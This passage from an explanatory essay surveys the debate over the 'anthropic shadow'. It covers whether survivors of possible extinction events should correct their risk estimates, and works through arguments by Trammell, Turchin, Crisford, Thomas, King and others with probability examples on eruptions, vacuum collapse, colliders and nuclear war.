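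Trammell did not object to calling the remaining gap an anthropic shadow. But he said the older arguments claimed that survivors should update less on the absence of a catastrophe than on the absence of any other event, such as rain. Finnveden found this convincing. Trammell's point also means that anyone who rejects the Doomsday Argument has no reason to keep the gap.

Finnveden still wondered about a class that moves through time, such as everyone alive at the same period in a young civilization's history. Trammell had already described a rule that would preserve the full shadow. It picks a time at random, then a world with someone alive at that time, while keeping each risk level at its prior probability. He thought nobody endorsed this rule, but later agreed that it could perhaps be framed as SSA with Finnveden's class. The two match closely only when there are many planets. In the two-year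 example with a single planet, SSA with the moving class still gives 5/14, because a dead world has no members of the class, while Trammell's rule stays at 1/2. Both agreed that the 2010 paper does not argue for such a class, and Finnveden thought it pretty wild to take for granted.

### The case for the shadow

Alexey Turchin defends a narrow reference class in *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), written with two anonymous coauthors partly to answer the objection that earlier people were also observers and could have found themselves before a catastrophe. The paper's answer is that "qualified observers" appeared only about 50 years ago. In a comment on Taylor's post, Turchin proposed counting only people who think about anthropics. Most of them began doing so in the 1990s or later, after the Cold War ended, and a nuclear war would have hit the university centers where such people work. He thinks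 this restores the shadow.

This class is less arbitrary than one defined by a number of years since the origin of language, because only people who ask the question need an answer to it. But it does not restore the no-update claim in Taylor's example. With one planet, extinction leaves no one to think about anthropics, so SSA drops the universes where it happens, and the probability of high risk is again 1.1%. Turchin's class also needs many planets with the same risk to restore the claim.

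It does offer a reply to Vassar's objection about the missing ruins. If nuclear war nearly wipes out the people who think about anthropics, most such people will live on planets that had no war, even if wars are common. The reduction would have to be extreme, though. If the chance of war were 99%, a war would have to cut their number by about 99.9% for fewer than a tenth of them to see ruins.

Turchin also answers the objection from SIA. He imagines one universe where random catastrophes sterilize half of the remaining Earth-like planets every 100 million years, and another where this takes 200 million years. After 4.5 billion years, the safer universe has 2^22.5, or about 6 million, times as many habitable planets left. (The paper gives 500 million.) Turchin accepts that we are therefore more likely to be in the safer universe. But he argues that if even the safest possible universe has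 some such hazard, a baseline shadow remains on every habitable planet.

That argument depends on knowing that no universe could be safer. If planets that last much longer are also possible, SIA favors them by an even larger factor. Evidence for a minimum hazard would have to come from geology or physics, and it would be a reason to expect danger whether or not observer selection hides anything.

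After another reader sent him to Crisford's post, Alexander defended the shadow more modestly. He no longer thought it was obviously true without strange assumptions, but he thought it might be true with assumptions about as strange as those behind the field's other paradoxes. There do seem to be many planets, and he said that anyone who does anthropics has to accept odd reference classes. Trammell doubted even this. He expected that any principle strong enough to produce the shadow would be one nobody has argued for, with implications most people would find significantly weirder than those of SSA or SIA.

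Alexander is right that a strange consequence cannot by itself rule out a theory in this field. But many planets produce a shadow only if they share the same unknown risk. That is plausible for a collider, since the laws of physics that would make it deadly on one planet would presumably make it deadly on all. It is much less plausible for the Cold War, where latent risk may depend on the rival powers' social systems, which could differ from planet to planet. To the extent that they do, there are both high-risk and low-risk planets, and survival is as strong evidence for low risk under SSA as under SIA, even with the narrow reference class.

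## Estimating risk from a historical record

Taylor's Cold War example involves a single danger that people either survived or didn't. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes have left a longer record that includes some events, and the underestimate claim is that survivors should raise the risk estimates they draw from it. Planets that still have people have had fewer catastrophes, on average, than their true rates would suggest, but Toby Crisford in 2022 and Teruji Thomas in 2024 each argued that this doesn't justify a correction.

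### Why the bias cancels

In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford replaces extinction with a harmless change in the color of the sky. Catastrophes strike an imaginary planet at random, at an unknown average rate. None kills everyone, but each has a fixed chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. After a million years, the sky is still blue. Planets with blue skies tend to have had unusually few catastrophes, so the inhabitants might think their own record understates the danger.

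They would be wrong to correct it, because the color of the sky depends on how many catastrophes there have been, and they have already counted those. A blue sky is more probable if the rate is low, so seeing one favors low rates. But given a blue sky, any particular number of catastrophes points to a higher rate than it otherwise would, and the two effects cancel exactly. Only the effects of the sky's color cancel. The number of catastrophes is still evidence about the rate, which answers one reader's objection that nobody could learn anything from history if the effects canceled.

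Thomas finds the same cancellation in a model close to the one in the 2010 paper. A supervolcanic eruption occurs before each generation with probability P, and life has a known chance of surviving each eruption. Suppose the chance of survival is 1 in 10, and the record covers 11 generations and contains one eruption, which people survived. The table compares two possible values of P.

| | P = 1/11 | P = 1/2 | Odds |
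|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that no eruption was fatal | 39.1% | 0.139% | 281:1 for the lower rate |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 9.9% | 38.6% | 3.9:1 for the higher rate |
| Both together | 3.86% | 0.0537% | 72:1 for the lower rate |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, ignoring survival | 38.6% | 0.537% | 72:1 for the lower rate |

Survival is itself evidence for the lower eruption rate, by 281 to 1. Combining this with the second row gives the same odds as for a coin that lands heads once in 11 tosses. Someone who looks only at the second row leaves out the evidence from survival, and will conclude that eruptions are probably much more common than the record suggests.

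The 2010 paper's formula for surviving N occasions with k disasters in the record, where α is the chance of a disaster and β the chance that it is lethal, already contains this result:

C(N, k) · α^k · (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

The last factor is the chance of surviving k disasters, and it does not contain α. So once k is known, survival gives no further evidence about α. If all values of α and β are equally likely beforehand, the average value of α afterwards is (k + 1)/(N + 2), however lethal disasters are. With four occasions, this average is 1/2 after two disasters and 1/6 after none.

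We can therefore use the paper's factor of 5.5 to predict how few events survivors' records will contain if we know the true rate, but not to calculate the rate from a record. Thomas calls the mistake of calculating it that way base-rate neglect. A doctor makes the same mistake by treating a negative test as proof that a patient is healthy, without considering how likely the disease was before the test.

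The prediction is useful when there is evidence about the rate from outside Earth's record. Ćirković and colleagues mention supernovae in other galaxies, telescope searches for asteroids, and craters on the Moon, where erosion is much slower. However, large numbers of lunar craters cannot yet be dated precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual bombardment about 3.9 billion years ago. If such sources showed that large impacts were common, a thin record on Earth would be less surprising than it looks.

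### Jack and Jill

In the first row of the table, survival counts as evidence. A defender of the shadow can accept this for the color of the sky, since people could have seen a green one, and still deny it for extinction. Thomas answers with a thought experiment. Jack is the latest in a long line of Earthlings. Jill lives at the same time on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and knows everything Jack knows about Earth's history. She would have existed even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so Thomas argues that she should estimate the eruption rate in the ordinary way.

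The only relevant difference in their evidence is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. If they knew only what they have in common, each would have to consider being either Jack or Jill. Thomas holds that these possibilities are equally likely whatever the eruption rate is. Finding out that he is Jack therefore gives Jack no information about the rate, and he should agree with Jill. She could have observed a dead Earth and he could not, but this shouldn't change their estimates, because what people should believe depends only on the evidence they have.

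Thomas says Jack cannot reply that he knew without looking that no eruption had been fatal, because Jack first had to learn that he was an Earthling. Until then, for all he knew, he might have been Jill.

Thomas also changes the example of the fisherman's net. Suppose someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Its large holes are then evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could not have caught one. Our existence resembles this redesigned net, because people are more likely to exist if fatal eruptions are rare.

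Thomas applies this reasoning even to eruptions that nobody could survive. Jack knows before he checks the rocks that there have been none, but he should still conclude that they are very rare. If all rates were equally probable beforehand, 1,000 generations without an eruption lower the average estimate to 1 in 1,002 per generation. By the same reasoning, and contrary to the 2010 paper, the fact that the Earth and Moon have survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays is evidence that colliders are safe.

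None of this relies on SSA or SIA, which address a difficulty that arises because eruptions affect how many people ever live. Suppose someone knows that he exists but not who he is, and he matches his beliefs to the known chance of an eruption. When he finds out who he is, the logic of the Doomsday Argument shifts his beliefs towards histories with fewer people, so they generally no longer match that chance. Thomas thinks the match matters for people in normal situations, who know who they are. In the bizarre situation of not knowing, he would "let the chips fall where they may". Otherwise nobody could reason about a coin toss without first working out how many people would live after heads and after tails. In the examples here, his approach gives the same answers as SIA.

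A follower of SSA who counts only survivors can accept what Thomas says about Jack and still deny that it applies to us. Suppose that there are many planets like Earth, all with the same unknown risk, and that each has a Martian neighbor like Jill. The Martians belong to the reference class no matter how many Earths perish, so they have the same effect as the people before the Cold War in Taylor's example with many planets, and survival is again evidence of low risk. Without the Martians, the complete shadow returns. But this view implies that what geologists should conclude from the Earth's rocks depends on whether anyone lives on Mars, which is hard to believe.

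### Two published estimates

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall published an estimate in 2019 of the risk of human extinction from natural hazards. By Thomas's account, they start from our species' survival for about 200,000 years. If the annual risk μ is constant, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−200,000μ). This is 99.8% if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million, and less than one in a million if it is 7 in 100,000. Our survival is therefore about a million times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

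But they worried about observer selection. If a species needs a long time to become able to study its own past, any species that does so will find a long record of survival, however dangerous the world is. So they repeated the calculation, assuming that humanity survived long enough to be able to study its past. If people reached this stage 50,000 years ago, only those 50,000 years count, and the odds fall from a million to one to about 33 to one. If people reached it only now, the record provides no evidence about the rate.

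Thomas objects that lasting until that stage is itself evidence of a low rate. All the evidence together is that humanity has lasted 200,000 years and has become an observer within that time. Its probability is

e^(−200,000μ) × the chance of becoming an observer by now, given survival

The second factor does not depend on μ for the hazards in the model, so it cancels when one compares two rates, and the odds are again a million to one. (It might not cancel for hazards that often set a species back without killing it.)

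To avoid the anthropic shadow, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom's 2005 argument from the late formation of the Earth, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, also takes the evolution of observers as given. According to Thomas, they found with 95% confidence that the average time between collapses of the quantum vacuum is at least 2.5 billion years. He instead uses the whole record, the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. If the average time is τ billion years, the chance of no collapse in that period is e^(−13.7/τ). This falls to 5% when τ is about 4.5, so using the whole record raises the lower bound from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years and nearly halves the upper bound on the rate of collapse.

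The case for Tegmark and Bostrom's correction is stronger here than for volcanoes, because many regions of space may share the same unknown rate of collapse. If they do, someone who follows SSA and counts only observers at a similar stage would have grounds to reason roughly as Tegmark and Bostrom did.

### What survivors should do

A rule for using evidence should lead to good decisions. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford imagines two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. You then have to play again, with either gun. Players who always keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who always switch survive both about once in 1,000. Yet if survival were no evidence about which gun you picked, you should be willing to switch for a trivial reward.

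Jonas Moss at first compared survivors to people outside the universe who are given a sample of one world by someone who has discarded every world with a green sky. Those people learn nothing from seeing a blue sky. Crisford replied that being alive is very different, especially if there is only one world, because then nothing guarantees that anyone will be there to see it. Moss later changed his mind but was still uncomfortable with pretending that we could have observed our own nonexistence.

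Christopher King made a more general argument in 2023, a month before Taylor's post. He asked which policy you would choose before the danger began. In his example, a coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero, and you die if it ever lands on one. Before each toss you state the probability of a one, and a friend receives more cookies the more accurate you are, whether or not you survive. After seven zeros, someone who ignores their survival as evidence still gives the fair coin a probability of 1/2 and so says 25%. Ordinary updating gives 1 in 258. King shows that you would also choose in advance to say 1 in 258 after seven zeros if you wanted to get your friend the most cookies.

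His general proof replaces death with a state in which you still exist but cannot act. If each outcome is worth as much to you as before, the best policy is the same in both versions. There is no anthropic shadow in the second version, because you always continue to exist. The argument applies most directly to dangers that begin during your lifetime. King conceded that someone born after the Cold War could not have chosen a policy before it, though he thought it would be very unnatural to suppose that the world had changed at one's own birth.

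The dispute over the Large Hadron Collider concerns the opposite mistake of treating the machine's failures as evidence that it is deadly. Vladimir Nesov's *No Anthropic Evidence* describes a game in which a hidden coin determines whether you will be shot when a second coin, flipped each round, lands tails. The second coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row. This isn't evidence that tails would have killed you, because heads is equally likely in each round whatever the hidden coin shows. The probability that you are in danger is still 50%. Quitting the game carries a 75% risk of death, so you should keep playing.

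King accepts that a long enough run of breakdowns would be evidence of a common cause, perhaps a cleaning company that keeps damaging the machine, or even a guardian who sabotages it because it is deadly. But that cause will probably produce the next breakdown too, so the run is no reason to fear that the machine will finally work.

Davis's calculation does hold under SSA if there are many planets with identical colliders and the reference class includes only people who live after the first attempt to run the collider. All of those people have seen a breakdown if the collider is deadly, but only one in five has if it is harmless.

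### How much a record can show

Even without an anthropic shadow, survival is often weak evidence that a risk is low. Suppose a danger had either a 50% or a 10% risk of causing extinction, with equal probability. Surviving once lowers the probability of the higher risk only to 36%, and if the same danger returned, the chance of extinction would still be 24%. Surviving five times lowers the probability of the higher risk to 5%.

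A short record also does little to distinguish between small risks. Eighty years without a nuclear war is good evidence against an annual risk of 10%, since the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 1 in 4,600. But the chance is 45% if the annual risk is 1% and 92% if it is 0.1%, so the record favors 0.1% over 1% by only about 2 to 1. People who began with different views about which is right will still disagree.

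These calculations also assume the risk stays the same over time. Humanity's 200,000 years are useful evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, but they tell us little about nuclear war because nobody had nuclear weapons for nearly all of that time. A new technology has no record of its own, and older records are relevant only if there is reason to think the dangers are similar. Without a relevant record, estimates have to come mainly from knowledge of how the technology could fail.

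Near misses provide evidence about risk beyond the fact of survival. The formula from the 2010 paper can include them if a "disaster" is a crisis and a "lethal" one is a crisis that ends in extinction. After four occasions with no crises, the average estimates are 1/6 for the chance of a crisis and 1/2 for its lethality, so the estimated risk of extinction on the next occasion is 8.3%. If two of the four occasions had crises, both survived, the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4, and the risk is 12.5%. Both risks are below the 25% that the model assumes before there is any record, but people who have had two near misses should be more worried than people who have had none.

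### Recent uses of the shadow

Some writers have continued to use the idea, including for dangers that have no record. The blogger Anatoly Karlin, writing as akarlin (2025), in *[Crosspost] Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, applies it to the future. He supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human abilities in all areas, is near and would probably be fatal. Futures in which humanity survives contain far more observers, so he thinks we are probably in the past of one of them. He concludes that we should expect some lesser catastrophe to delay AGI. His main candidates are bioterrorism involving AI and a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where most cutting-edge chips are made. He guesses that a conventional war would delay AGI by perhaps five years and a nuclear one by several decades.

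Karlin assumes for the sake of his essay that the anthropic shadow is valid, and cites Taylor's post in a footnote as a critique without answering it. In a simple model, neither of the rules she considers, SIA and SSA, supports his conclusion. Under SIA, finding that you live before the danger cancels the extra weight given to populous futures. Under SSA, it is evidence that few people will come later. Karlin's argument therefore works only if surviving futures add observers who seem to live now. He suggests that advanced civilizations will simulate their own past, but admits that nobody knows whether simulated people would have experiences. He also accepts that if most surviving worlds got through by building AGI quickly, there is no reason to expect a war.

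Alexey Turchin objected in a comment that a five-year delay would add too few observers to matter. He thought the delay would have to last about 1,000 years at roughly our present level of civilization.

A later LessWrong post, *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, argues that whether or not the anthropic shadow is valid, people who bet on events linked to extinction need not worry about losses they won't live to pay. Suppose a war has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 50% chance of killing everyone. Out of 100 cases, someone survives in 95, and war breaks out in only 5 of those. A contract that pays a dollar if war breaks out is therefore worth about 5 cents to a trader who cares only about money he can spend. Leaving out the cases without survivors is correct when pricing the contract, but the probability of war is still 10%, and anyone who reads it off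 the market price will underestimate it by almost half.
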